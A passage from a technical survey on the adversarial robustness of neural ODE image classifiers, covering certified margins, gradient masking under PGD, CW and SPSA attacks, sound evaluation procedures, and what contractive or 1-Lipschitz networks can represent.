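The state z is now a list of class probabilities, and the region for class y consists of the states in which z_y is the largest entry. Every solution starts at the centre, where all classes are equally probable. The image again enters through f. At each moment, the network outputs a velocity, and a projection replaces it with the nearest one that keeps the entries non-negative and their sum equal to 1.

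On the boundary of the region, class y is tied with a rival i. The state can't cross if z_y is rising faster than z_i. To allow for perturbations of the image up to ε in l2, Huang and colleagues require

f_y − f_i ≥ √2 Lε

at every such tie, where L is the Lipschitz constant of f with respect to the image. This is the familiar margin certificate applied to velocities instead of scores. With L = 1 and ε = 0.141, class y must gain on every tied rival at a rate of at least 0.2.

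Because the solution starts at a tie, class y takes the lead at once for any perturbation smaller than ε. It can't lose that lead later, because y would move ahead again at any new tie. The guarantee therefore holds for the whole classifier at every later time, and it covers any image that passes the check, whether or not it was in the training set. However, it assumes an exact solution of the ODE, and a solver step that is too long could still cross the boundary.

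The boundary contains infinitely many states, so how can a computer check them all? Huang and colleagues do it in two stages:

1. They list every tied state whose entries are multiples of 1/N. They prove that each state on the boundary is within 1/N of a listed one in every entry.
2. They check the inequality at each listed state with enough to spare that it must also hold at all the states nearby.

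The extra margin required at the listed states depends on how fast f can change with the state. With ten classes and N = 40, a boundary state can be up to √10/40, or 0.079, from the nearest listed one. If f has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the state, the difference f_y − f_i can change by up to 0.11 over that distance. The difference at the listed states must therefore be 0.31 instead of 0.2, or 0.42 if N = 20.

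Huang and colleagues use orthogonal layers to obtain the constant of 1. This is valid for changes to the image, but the true constant for changes to the state can exceed 1, because the projection limits how fast each entry may fall and that limit varies with the state, at a slope of about 2. The check therefore needs a larger margin than their figure implies. Their main results avoid the problem by using CROWN, a program that bounds a network's output over a box of inputs, together with bounds on the projection that account for the changing limit. With this method they certified 42.3% of CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 0.141.

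The computation needed for the check grows with the number of states. For ten classes, N = 20 gives 367,000 states and N = 40 gives 41 million. CROWN took 240 seconds to check the 41 million states, compared with 2.8 seconds for the Lipschitz method. With 100 classes and N = 40 there would be more than 10³⁰ states, so this form of the check can't scale to CIFAR-100. Huang and colleagues list higher-dimensional ODEs as future work.

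Their other experiment, on keeping a simulated two-wheeled Segway upright, shows how much the certificate's requirements add to LyaNet's. Basic LyaNet training kept 90.2% of trajectories within the safe region, but only 52.6% when an adversary altered the vehicle's parameters by up to 2%. Training on the boundary of the region and on adversarial parameters raised both figures to 100%, and the controller passed the formal check.

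### The edge of the basin

Separate attractors keep the classes apart however long the flow runs. SODEF and LyaNet have almost no reported loss of clean accuracy, unlike the damped Hamiltonian network. The Lipschitz limits used for FI-ODE's certificate, however, reduced its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.8% to 78.3%.

But an attractor doesn't make an image near the edge of its basin more robust. In the example dz/dt = z − z³, a state that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.998 by T = 5, far from the boundary at 0, yet shifting the starting state by just over 0.1 can still send it toward −1. If the network predicts the class from the sign of the final state, the flow doesn't change any predictions, because no solution crosses zero. It increases the margin and the Lipschitz constant together. Robustness depends on how far from the edge the input layer places each image, and running the ODE for longer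 can't increase that distance.

In TisODE and SODEF, the edge lies among the initial states, and neither method measures the distance to it. LyaNet and FI-ODE start every image from the same state, so their edge lies among the images, because the prediction must change somewhere between two images of different classes. A contractive flow gives one bound that holds for every pair of states, and a designer can calculate it from the weights. With several attractors, no such bound exists across the edges, so someone has to locate them, and of the four methods only FI-ODE tries to.

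## Gradient masking in attacks on neural ODEs

In most experiments so far, the evidence that a neural ODE is robust is that an attack on it failed. The dynamics may have resisted the attack, or the attack may have followed useless gradients. Both cases give the same accuracy, so further tests are needed to tell them apart.

### How masking arises and how to spot it

A neural ODE can mislead a gradient-based attack in several ways:

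- The network may be very confident. With two classes, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the margin M has size 1/(1 + exp(M)), which is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at M = 20. PGD normally uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny gradient would be harmless in exact arithmetic. In single precision, rounding errors can decide the sign.
- The flow may contract strongly, which shrinks backpropagated gradients along with perturbations.
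- The solver may make choices that depend on the image, such as how many steps to take. The computed output can jump when a choice changes, and no gradient describes a jump.

Gradient masking is usually detected by comparing attacks whose results are predictable when the gradients are good. PGD should lower accuracy at least as much as FGSM. A larger perturbation limit should lower it further, eventually to near zero. An attack made directly on the network should do better than one made for a different network, and a gradient-based attack should do better than a gradient-free one. The opposite result in any of these comparisons suggests that the attack is failing, because of either the network or a bad attack configuration. But getting the expected results doesn't prove that the attack is close to the worst case.

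### The SONet block and its stability theorem

The most informative experiment comes from *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* by Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one that developed FI-ODE. They designed a stable neural ODE called SONet, found it remarkably robust to PGD, and then investigated whether the robustness was real.

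Each SONet block has two groups of units, x and z, which drive each other:

dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx), dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz).

Here γ is a small damping constant. Put x and z into a single state s, and let A be the skew-symmetric matrix [[0, −Wᵀ], [W, 0]]. The block is then

ds/dt = σ((A − γI)s).

If σ were linear and γ were zero, the state would only rotate and all distances would stay the same. Huang and colleagues state a theorem that the block is Lyapunov stable when σ is strictly increasing and γ is small and positive. This means that two outputs stay within any chosen distance δ of each other at all times if their inputs are close enough together.

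The proof begins with the Jacobian, D(A − γI), where D is the diagonal matrix of slopes. This matrix has the same eigenvalues as D^½(A − γI)D^½, whose symmetric part is −γD. Every eigenvalue of the Jacobian therefore has a negative real part, but this doesn't imply the proof's conclusion that the norm of the state never increases.

Eigenvalues with negative real parts don't guarantee that distances shrink, especially when D changes as the state moves. In the earlier two-unit example with unequal slopes, which is this block with W = 1 and γ = 0.01, some perturbations grow even though the eigenvalues have real part −0.0055.

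The length of the state can also grow. With the same W and γ, if σ is tanh and the state starts at x = z = 3, its length rises from 4.24 to about 4.46 by time 1. Even a correct bound on the length of one state wouldn't limit the distance between two states.

The experiments also set γ to zero, which the theorem excludes. With tanh and W = 1, the undamped block is, in rotated coordinates, the system Galimberti and colleagues used to show that neighbouring solutions can drift apart without limit. So the theorem gives no reason to expect robust classifications in these experiments.

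### Strong results under PGD

Huang and colleagues nevertheless reported striking results on CIFAR-10. They modified a ten-layer ResNet in two ways. SONet replaces every layer with one of their blocks, and SOBlock replaces only the first layer. They trained both networks on clean images alone and, for comparison, trained the original ResNet with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images.

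Under 20 steps of PGD with an l-infinity limit of 0.031 (about 8/255), SOBlock kept 62.35% accuracy and the TRADES network 45.24%. On clean images, SOBlock reached 91.57% and the TRADES network 76.29%. A single new layer had apparently outperformed adversarial training on both measures without training on attacked images.

The full SONet did slightly worse than SOBlock, at 61.62%. This is odd if stable dynamics cause the robustness, since SONet has stable blocks throughout and SOBlock has an ordinary ResNet after its first layer. In both models, however, every gradient an attacker uses has to pass through an ODE solver to reach the pixels.

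### Changing only the solver

Huang and colleagues then varied the solver, using a larger base network and retraining it each time. Euler and RK4 used fixed steps of length 1, while Dopri5, a popular adaptive solver, adjusted its step size during integration. The table gives accuracy under PGD for SOBlock and for a plain neural ODE without the skew-symmetric structure.

| Solver | SOBlock, 20 steps | SOBlock, 1,000 steps | Plain, 20 steps | Plain, 1,000 steps |
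|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RK4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Dopri5, tolerance 0.1 | 71.20% | 63.20% | 42.69% | 13.14% |
| Dopri5, tolerance 0.01 | 64.66% | 46.40% | 37.20% | 8.36% |
| Dopri5, tolerance 0.001 | 63.87% | 46.20% | 36.19% | 7.75% |

With a fixed-step solver, the stable block (SOBlock) provides no robustness. With Dopri5, an adaptive solver, even the plain neural ODE seems fairly robust to 20 steps of PGD. Under the same attack, SOBlock had between 58% and 67% accuracy with two other adaptive solvers, Bosh3 and adaptive Heun. The skew-symmetric structure seems to increase this apparent robustness, but only when the solver is adaptive.

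The differences in clean accuracy were too small to explain the collapse of the fixed-step networks. SOBlock classified 94.41% of clean images correctly with Euler, 92.06% with RK4 and 94.22% with Dopri5 at a tolerance of 0.1.

### How adaptive steps disturb the gradient

Dopri5 computes each step to both fourth-order and fifth-order accuracy, using the same evaluations of f. The difference between the two results, scaled by the tolerance, is the estimated error err. If err is at most 1, the solver accepts the step. Otherwise it tries again with a shorter one. The next step has length

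h_new = h × safety factor × (1/err)^(1/5),

which the solver keeps between one fifth and ten times the current length.

The step lengths therefore depend on the image. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, the solver took two steps from time 0 to time 1 at a tolerance of 0.1. After the first PGD iteration, the first step ended at time 0.262. After 100 iterations it ended at 0.253, and after 1,000 it ended at 0.244. At a tolerance of 0.001, the solver took three steps at first and four by the thousandth iteration.

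When an attacker changes a pixel, the computed final state changes partly because the dynamics start from a different point and partly because the solver takes different steps. If backpropagation treats the step lengths as fixed, the gradient omits the effect of the different steps. A looser tolerance allows larger numerical errors, so changing the steps can alter the result more. Huang and colleagues conclude that this effect misleads PGD.

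The ablation is convincing evidence that the apparent robustness depends on the solver, but it doesn't fully establish why. Making the tolerance 100 times stricter lowers SOBlock's accuracy under 20-step PGD by only 7 points. If numerical errors were the whole explanation, accuracy should have fallen much closer to the 0% of the fixed-step solvers. For Bosh3 and adaptive Heun, accuracy isn't highest at the loosest tolerance. Huang and colleagues suggest that low-order solvers train less accurately when the tolerance is too large.

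The two versions also differ in more than adaptivity. The Euler version covers the whole interval in one fixed step of length 1, so it is a single residual layer, while Dopri5 takes several steps. Retraining gives each solver different weights, and perhaps different margins. A cleaner test would keep one set of weights and compare adaptive steps with fixed steps of about the same length.

### Attacks that don't depend on the cross-entropy gradient

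Two other attacks give more decisive evidence. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack also uses gradients, but its loss depends directly on the gap between the class scores, so the gradients don't fade as the network becomes confident. SPSA uses no gradients. Huang and colleagues ran CW for up to 100 iterations and SPSA for 20, with 32 random samples per iteration. The table adds these results to the PGD results, all at a limit of 0.031. The two TRADES networks differ in the weight on the penalty.

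| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36% | 61.62% | 24.25% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| SOBlock | 91.57% | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
| ResNet, TRADES weight 1 | 82.74% | 37.64% | 35.78% | 35.78% | 69.97% |
| ResNet, TRADES weight 6 | 76.29% | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

The results for the TRADES networks are what we would expect without gradient masking. PGD has already converged after 20 steps, so extra steps hardly change accuracy, and SPSA is much weaker than PGD. On SOBlock, by contrast, SPSA lowers accuracy 44 percentage points further than 1,000 steps of PGD. Each attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lowest figure in a row is the tightest bound. SOBlock's true robust accuracy on these images is 0%, and SONet's is at most 11.20%.

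SONet also shows that a longer attack isn't a sufficient check. A thousand steps of PGD revealed much of SONet's weakness but left SOBlock, the more fragile network, with 55% accuracy.

CW's success complicates the solver-based explanation for PGD's failure. CW computes its gradients through the same adaptive solver as PGD, at the loosest tolerance tested, and still reduces SOBlock's accuracy to zero. The gradients therefore retain enough information for a successful attack. PGD probably fails because of the solver combined with the cross-entropy loss, and running PGD with a loss based on the score gap would help separate their effects. Either way, solver tolerance is a poor defence, since an attacker can get around it by changing the loss.

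Yan and colleagues used ten fixed Euler steps, so adaptive step selection can't explain the advantage they measured for neural ODEs. Other kinds of masking remain possible.

### A second look at SODEF

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) independently evaluated SODEF in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, along with eight other defences that perform some kind of iterative computation when they classify an image. Neural ODEs fit this description because their solvers are iterative. The original papers had overestimated the robustness of all nine defences.

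Kang and colleagues placed SODEF after a network already trained with TRADES and reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack rose by about 4 points. They also ran AutoAttack on the TRADES network alone and transferred the resulting images to SODEF. Croce and colleagues found a flaw in this transfer. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails or when the network already misclassifies the image. Because the TRADES network is robust, most of the transferred images were clean.

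Croce and colleagues instead used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step length. They ran it for 100 iterations on the TRADES network with three different losses and kept the perturbed image whether or not it fooled that network. They then tested SODEF on these images. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first two rows use 1,000 test images.

| Base network and limit | Without SODEF | With SODEF, AutoAttack images transferred | With SODEF, APGD images transferred |
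|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, l-infinity 8/255 | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| TRADES, l2 0.5 | 59.1% | 66.8% | 58.2% |
| Larger network, l-infinity 8/255 | 66.56% | not reported | 65.02% |

Kang and colleagues claimed 71.28% robust accuracy for the larger network, but this falls to 64.20% when an image counts as robust only if it survives both APGD transfer and AutoAttack. The reported gain from SODEF disappears, and SODEF may even make the base network slightly less robust, although differences of one or two percentage points on 1,000 images are weak evidence of harm.

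This attack never differentiates through the ODE, so masking in the ODE can't stop it. Kang and colleagues' own results contained a further hint of masking. FAB, a gradient-based attack in AutoAttack, lowered the TRADES network's accuracy to 54.18%. With SODEF attached, accuracy under FAB was 82.92%, only about 2 points below clean accuracy.

Croce and colleagues tested SODEF only on CIFAR-10, so they didn't directly check its most striking result, 79.10% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 at an l2 limit of 0.5. That result is hard to believe, because the SODEF paper reported only 67.75% on the much easier CIFAR-10 with the same limit and an adversarially trained base network, and the transferred attack reduced that to about 58%.

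### TisODE and LyaNet under AutoAttack

In Kang and colleagues' tests, TisODE kept only 4.06% accuracy under the same AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, compared with 1.33% for an ordinary neural ODE and 0% for a network without an ODE. Square again missed nearly all of the adversarial examples, leaving TisODE with 86.32% accuracy.

LyaNet's AutoAttack result comes from *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* (2025), which introduces Zubov-Net, a neural ODE that learns a region of attraction for each class and uses the same learned functions to classify the final state. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity limit of 16/255, twice the usual limit. The transferred attack uses images made to attack an ordinary neural ODE and a ResNet-18. The third row gives the range for three networks trained with different forms of adversarial training.

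| Network | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Transferred | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LyaNet | 88.3% | 55.2% | 22.9% | 16.2% | 4.3% |
| Zubov-Net | 91.3% | 59.4% | 23.1% | 24.9% | 6.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 87.4–87.9% | not reported | 55.2–57.1% | 37.2–45.3% | 12.3–25.1% |
| Zubov-Net with TRADES | 88.8% | not reported | 58.4% | 47.2% | 25.8% |

LyaNet's accuracy drops from 55% under PGD to 4% under AutoAttack. Its results have nearly all the usual signs of a failing attack. Transferred and gradient-free attacks reduce accuracy far more than direct PGD does. FGSM is also more effective than PGD, leaving 48.1% accuracy. Doubling the perturbation limit from 8/255 to 16/255 reduces LyaNet's PGD accuracy by less than a tenth of a point.

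The most likely explanation for PGD's weak results is a flaw in how the experimenters set up the attack, not LyaNet's dynamics. An undefended ResNet-18 in the same experiments, which has no ODE, kept 52% accuracy under PGD at 16/255, when its accuracy should have been close to zero. FGSM was also more effective than PGD against this network, as it was against LyaNet. The step length wasn't the problem, since ten steps could cover 1.25 times the permitted distance.

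The AutoAttack figures are more credible. They show that LyaNet is less robust than the adversarially trained networks, but not how it would do at 8/255, the limit at which Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues reported 41.0% under PGD. Adding Zubov-Net to TRADES gives the best result in the table, but it beats the best of the adversarially trained networks by less than a point.

### The transfer test for the contraction penalty

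Zakwan and colleagues checked their penalised networks for gradient masking with a transfer test on MNIST. They generated adversarial images against an ordinary neural ODE with the same architecture, then tested the penalised networks on them. The table gives the penalised networks' mean accuracy.

| Attack | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.02 | Limit 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, direct | 94.8% | 84.9% | 68.0% |
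| FGSM, transferred | 96.9% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| PGD, direct | 94.7% | 84.0% | 64.9% |
| PGD, transferred | 97.0% | 94.9% | 89.3% |

The direct attack is stronger in every column. With perturbations limited to 0.03, the penalised networks keep 64.9% accuracy when PGD attacks them directly and 89.3% when it attacks through the ordinary network. Zakwan and colleagues conclude that the penalty doesn't mask gradients.

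The test rules out the most severe masking. If the penalised networks' gradients were useless, direct PGD couldn't have found so many adversarial images that the transferred attack missed. The networks also use fixed Euler steps, so they avoid the problem that affects SONet. Their results are therefore more trustworthy than most results for neural ODEs with adaptive solvers.

Even if direct PGD lowers accuracy more than a transferred attack does, it may be far from the worst case. The test could give the same two accuracies if the true robust accuracy were 20%. A transferred attack is also easy to beat when the images come from an undefended network. In the Zubov-Net experiments, adversarially trained networks kept over 55% accuracy on images transferred from undefended networks but no more than about 25% under AutoAttack. The transferred attack on SODEF worked because Croce and colleagues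 took the images from SODEF's own base network, which shares its features.

Zakwan and colleagues used only FGSM and PGD attacks. A CW attack and a gradient-free attack would test for the pattern that revealed gradient masking in SONet, and both would take little compute because the MNIST networks are small.

### What a sound test requires

Croce and colleagues extend the checklist of Carlini and colleagues to defences with iterative computation. Applied to neural ODEs, their advice and the failures above suggest the following procedure:

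1. Run the attack on an undefended network first. If that network keeps much of its accuracy at the usual limit, fix the attack before testing anything else.
2. Attack the whole classifier, including its solver, with APGD. Use several losses, at least one of them based on the score gap, and several restarts. Increase the number of steps until accuracy stops falling.
3. If gradients through the solver are unreliable, run the real network forwards but use a simpler approximation for the gradients. Croce and colleagues recommend this technique, known as BPDA, when gradients vanish or don't exist. For a neural ODE, a fixed-step solver with the same weights is a natural approximation.
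4. Transfer attacks from the same network without its ODE and from other robust networks. Always pass on the perturbed image with the highest loss, even if it didn't fool the network it came from.
5. Add gradient-free attacks, such as Square, which uses the class scores, and RayS, which needs only the predicted class.
6. Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack, and compare the result with the same network without the ODE.

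AutoAttack covers part of this list, but its designers built it for networks with a fixed computation. Croce and colleagues advise against relying on it alone to test defences like these, and recommend designing an attack for each defence.

For a neural ODE, a report should also state the solver, its tolerance or step length, and the integration time T, since measured accuracy can depend on all of them. The simplest precaution is to use fixed steps for both training and testing. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, SOBlock's clean accuracy was about 2 points lower with fixed RK4 steps than with Dopri5 at a tolerance of 0.1, but no lower with fixed Euler steps. Fixed steps also turn the classifier into a finite network for which a designer can prove a Lipschitz bound. A certificate from such a bound doesn't depend on any attack, so gradient masking can't inflate it.

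## What a contractive network can still represent

A contractive flow brings every pair of states closer together, including pairs from different classes, so it might destroy the differences that a classifier needs. In *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*, De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) warn that requiring contractivity can considerably lower accuracy, and call a trade-off between stability and accuracy inevitable. Whether they are right depends on what contraction rules out, and it rules out less than it might seem to.

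### No flow can tear or merge regions

There are functions that no neural ODE, contractive or not, can represent. A flow is continuous, and running the equation backwards inverts it, so it can bend and stretch the state space but can't tear a region apart or merge two points. On a line, it can't even swap −1 and 1, because the two solutions would have to meet on the way. In *Augmented Neural ODEs*, Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019) trained a flow to make this swap. It sent every point to zero, which minimises the squared error if swapping is impossible.

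Suppose one class fills a disc of radius 1 in the plane and the other fills the ring around it between radii 2 and 3. A linear output layer can separate them only if the flow moves the disc and the ring to opposite sides of a straight line. The flow cannot carry the disc out through the ring because solutions never cross, so the ring always surrounds the disc. Dupont and colleagues prove that no neural ODE in the plane with a linear output layer can represent this classifier.

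A finite training set leaves gaps in the ring, and a flow can squeeze the disc's points through them. Dupont and colleagues saw this happen, but the flow became harder to compute and generalized poorly to new points. A ResNet doesn't have this problem because its discrete steps can jump across the ring.

Adding a dimension also makes the disc and the ring separable. Give each point a height that starts at zero, keep its position in the plane fixed, and let the height rise at the rate x² + y². After one unit of time, the disc lies at heights up to 1 and the ring at heights of 4 or more, so a horizontal plane separates them. An extra dimension also helps on a line. *Embedding Capabilities of Neural ODEs* (2023) gives the example of the map from x to −x, which no one-dimensional neural ODE can represent, but a half-turn in the plane carries (x, 0) to (−x, 0). *Approximation Capabilities of Neural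 ODEs and Invertible Residual Networks* (2019) proves that doubling the number of dimensions is enough to approximate any continuous map with a continuous inverse.

Dupont and colleagues tested the idea on images by adding channels of zeros. With the same number of parameters, test accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% on MNIST, from 53.7% to 60.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.0% to 83.5% on SVHN.

Most of the image classifiers in earlier sections have an input layer that adds channels. In any case, an ordinary neural ODE has the same topological limit as a contractive one, so that limit can't be why contraction lowers accuracy.

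### Nothing collapses in finite time

Contraction draws all solutions towards a single trajectory, but they reach it only as time goes to infinity. If f has Lipschitz constant K, the flow over time T shrinks distances by a factor of at most exp(KT). With K = 3 and T = 1, two states keep at least about 5% of their original distance, so different images still have different final states.

A contractive flow can even separate the disc from the ring. Let a be the extra height, starting at zero, and let r be the point's current distance from the centre. Take

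dx/dt = −x, dy/dt = −y, da/dt = r − a.

This flow contracts at rate 1/2. At time 1, a point's height is 0.37 times its original distance from the centre, so the disc lies at heights up to 0.37 and the ring at 0.74 or more. A threshold of 0.55 puts the decision boundary at radius 1.5, halfway between the classes. Every point in either class can move by up to 0.5 without changing the prediction. No classifier could guarantee a larger margin for every point, because the classes are only 1 apart.

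The contraction rate certifies a smaller radius. A point at the disc's edge is 0.18 below the threshold, and the rate guarantees only that the flow multiplies distances by at most 0.61, so the certified radius is 0.18/0.61 ≈ 0.30. The general bound is loose here, but being contractive does not make the classifier any worse.

Contraction restricts which maps a flow can represent. Celledoni and colleagues prove that expansive, contractive and sphere-preserving flows together can approximate any composition of smooth flows. (A sphere-preserving flow keeps each state at a fixed distance from the origin.) Contractive flows alone can't do this, because they can't move two states further apart. But a classifier needs less than this, since it only has to put each image on the correct side of a boundary.

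### Separated classes allow a robust classifier

A non-expansive network can't move two images further apart than they were in the input. This limits the certified radius, but it doesn't limit accuracy if the classes are separated. Suppose that every image in class A is at least 2r from every image in class B. Let d_A(x) be the distance from x to the nearest image in A, define d_B(x) in the same way, and use the score

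F(x) = (d_B(x) − d_A(x))/2.

The network predicts A when F is positive and B when it is negative. This classifier is perfect on both classes, with a certified radius of r:

1. By the triangle inequality, moving x by a distance s changes d_A and d_B by at most s each. F therefore changes by at most s, so it is 1-Lipschitz.
2. For an image in A, d_A = 0 and d_B ≥ 2r, so F ≥ r. For an image in B, F ≤ −r.
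3. A perturbation smaller than r therefore can't change the sign of F for any image in either class.

With more classes, the score for class i can be max(0, r − dᵢ(x)). At most one score is positive at any point, and the gap between any two scores changes by at most s when x moves a distance s, so the radius is again r. The argument works in any norm.

A score function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can represent any decision boundary between two classes. Replacing a classifier's score with the distance to its decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, gives a 1-Lipschitz score with the same predictions. Brau and colleagues call this a signed distance classifier, and its certified radius is exactly the distance to the boundary. The same boundaries are possible with a constant below 1, because scaling down the score doesn't change the predictions.

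A particular contractive flow can still make the problem harder by shrinking some directions more than others. Suppose that the flow receives the image directly, contracts at rate c, and has dynamics with Lipschitz constant K. The classes are then at least 2r exp(−KT) apart at time T, while the flow multiplies perturbations by at most exp(−cT). Applying the distance construction to the final states gives a certified radius of at least

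r exp(−(K − c)T).

If the flow shrinks every direction equally, K = c and the guarantee stays at r. With K = 3, c = 1 and T = 1, it falls to 14% of r. The reduction depends on how unevenly the flow contracts, so strong contraction alone does not weaken the guarantee.

### What 1-Lipschitz ResNets can approximate

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) prove in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* that a practical network can at least approximate the function defined by the distance construction. Their networks use the non-expansive gradient-flow layer from earlier, x − hWᵀσ(Wx + b), with ReLU as σ, ‖W‖ ≤ 1 and h between 0 and 2. Their first theorem shows that networks of these layers, with unlimited width and depth, can approximate every scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region as closely as desired in the maximum error.

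One version of the proof builds the function out of comparisons. With W = (−1, 1)/√2, b = 0 and h = 2, a layer turns two numbers into their maximum and minimum, for example (3, 5) into (5, 3). Any continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces is a maximum of minimums of linear functions (with constant terms). The network computes those linear functions and compares them two at a time. It can therefore represent every 1-Lipschitz function of this type exactly and approximate any other 1-Lipschitz function.

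The first theorem doesn't limit the norm of the input layer, and instead covers only networks that happen to be 1-Lipschitz overall. This is a drawback in practice because existing designs hold the input layer's norm at 1, and Murari and colleagues say their theory doesn't show whether those networks are universal approximators.

The second theorem fixes this with explicit limits on every layer and a width of d + 3 for an input with d entries, which is 787 for MNIST. Of these channels, 784 carry an unchanged copy of the image through the network. The other three hold the two numbers being compared and the largest minimum so far. Linear maps between the residual layers compute each new linear function from the stored image, so the network needs more depth instead of more width.

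Together with the distance construction, this answers the objection. If a 1-Lipschitz network approximates F to within 0.1r, its score on every image has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 0.9r. The network therefore classifies every image correctly, with a certified radius of at least 0.9r.

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. It also doesn't bound the depth, which may be enormous for images. The second theorem covers only a single score, which is enough for two classes. Murari and colleagues prove an approximation result for several scores, but the networks in it needn't be 1-Lipschitz themselves. The comparison layers fold the space, which an exact flow can't do, so the theorem applies to finite networks rather than to neural ODEs.

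### Neural ODEs with a bounded logarithmic norm

De Marinis, Murari and colleagues (2025), in *Approximation properties of neural ODEs*, study a continuous-time network with a linear input layer, the ODE dz/dt = σ(Az + b) run up to time 1, and a linear output layer. With no limits on the weights, it can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if the state has enough dimensions. The proof uses an ODE whose units don't interact, so the flow acts like an ordinary activation function on each unit. Because this function isn't a polynomial, a classical theorem guarantees that a network with one hidden layer can use it to approximate any continuous function.

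They then limit the parts of the network separately:

- If only the flow has a Lipschitz limit, the network can still approximate everything, because the linear layers can make up for the lost expansion.
- If only the linear layers have fixed norms, it can also approximate everything, provided that the flow may include extra periods of expansion before and after the main ODE.
- If both have limits, some functions are out of reach. A network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 5 can't approximate f(x) = 10x closely.

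The last case is a problem if the task is to predict the value of f, but not for a classifier that uses only the sign of the score, because 5x and 10x have the same sign.

De Marinis and colleagues also bound the error from correcting a trained network. If changing A by a matrix Δ brings the worst-case logarithmic norm down to δ, and the output layer has norm 1, the outputs move by at most

C ‖Δ‖ (exp(δ) − 1)/δ,

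where C is the greatest length that the original state reaches. At δ = 0, the last factor is 1. With C = 10 and ‖Δ‖ = 0.1, for example, the outputs move by at most 1, so no prediction with a margin above 1.41 can change. They also derive a lower bound on the error, which holds only under a condition on the directions in which the solutions separate. Both bounds keep the other weights fixed. De Marinis and colleagues report that retraining those weights recovers accuracy without changing the Lipschitz bound, so the bounds don't show how well the best network with a given δ could do.

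*Autonomous-Flow-Based Generation* (2025) shows that chains of ReLU neural ODEs can approximate any map in a class of compositions of flows. Their Lipschitz constant doesn't grow as the approximation improves, although it may be well above 1. But the bound on the number of parameters per ODE is very large, about 16d²(n + 1)ᵈ for a state with d entries and a precision setting n. For d = 10 and n = 9, it is 1.6 × 10¹³.

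### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

De Marinis and colleagues support their claim of an inevitable trade-off by citing *The Troublesome Kernel*, a paper by Gottschling and colleagues on inverse problems, where a network has to recover a signal from measurements. Ehrhardt and colleagues give an example in which the measurement matrix shrinks the signal's component in one direction to a quarter of its length. To recover the signal accurately, the network has to stretch that component by a factor of 4, which also amplifies any noise in it. A classifier doesn't have to recover a signal, so this argument doesn't directly apply to it.

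In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) describe a trade-off between accuracy and robustness in classification. Their artificial data have one strong feature that usually matches the label and many weak features that each carry a little information about it. Suppose the label is 1 or −1, and the strong feature equals it 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 weak features has an average of 0.03 times the label and noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier that averages the weak features is 99.9% accurate, but an attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can reverse the sign of their averages, reducing accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. No architecture can avoid this trade-off on data like these.

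Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that images from different classes in standard datasets are further apart than twice the usual attack limits. Given this separation, the distance construction shows that a perfect robust classifier exists for those images.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. In the artificial data above, noise makes almost any two samples differ by several units in some feature, far more than twice the attack limit of 0.06, so a finite sample would look well separated even though the trade-off is unavoidable. The trade-off depends on whether the full classes are separated, including images that nobody has collected. Human vision is better evidence that they are, since people usually still recognise an image after a change of 8/255 per pixel.

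Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022), in *Pay attention to your loss*, argue that the loss function controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in 1-Lipschitz networks. For example, if two images from different classes are at an l2 distance of 1, a 1-Lipschitz network with two scores can give them equal margins of at most 0.71. At temperature 1, the cross-entropy loss then assigns the correct class a probability of only 0.67, so the gradient still favors wider margins, which the network can't produce. At temperature 0.1, the same network gives a probability above 0.999. The predictions and certified radii are identical at both temperatures, but, as in the earlier comparison, the higher temperature gives difficult images less weight in training.

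### Where the lost accuracy comes from

The best evidence from neural ODEs is an MNIST experiment in which De Marinis and colleagues used their method to correct and retrain a network with a range of targets δ. The table gives validation accuracy on clean images and under FGSM attacks at two l-infinity limits.

| Target δ | Bound on the flow's stretching | Clean | FGSM, 0.06 | FGSM, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
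| 2 | 7.4 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 6.2% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 97.7% | 69.0% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 1 | 96.8% | 82.6% | 38.4% |
| −0.4 | 0.67 | 95.7% | 82.4% | 45.8% |
| −1 | 0.37 | 93.1% | 77.5% | 41.2% |
| −2 | 0.14 | 90.3% | 73.9% | 41.8% |

Making the flow non-expansive lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. The group's "structured" network is also non-expansive, but it lost about 7 points on MNIST. Non-expansiveness alone doesn't require a loss that large, so most of it must come from the network's particular form of dynamics or from how it trains.

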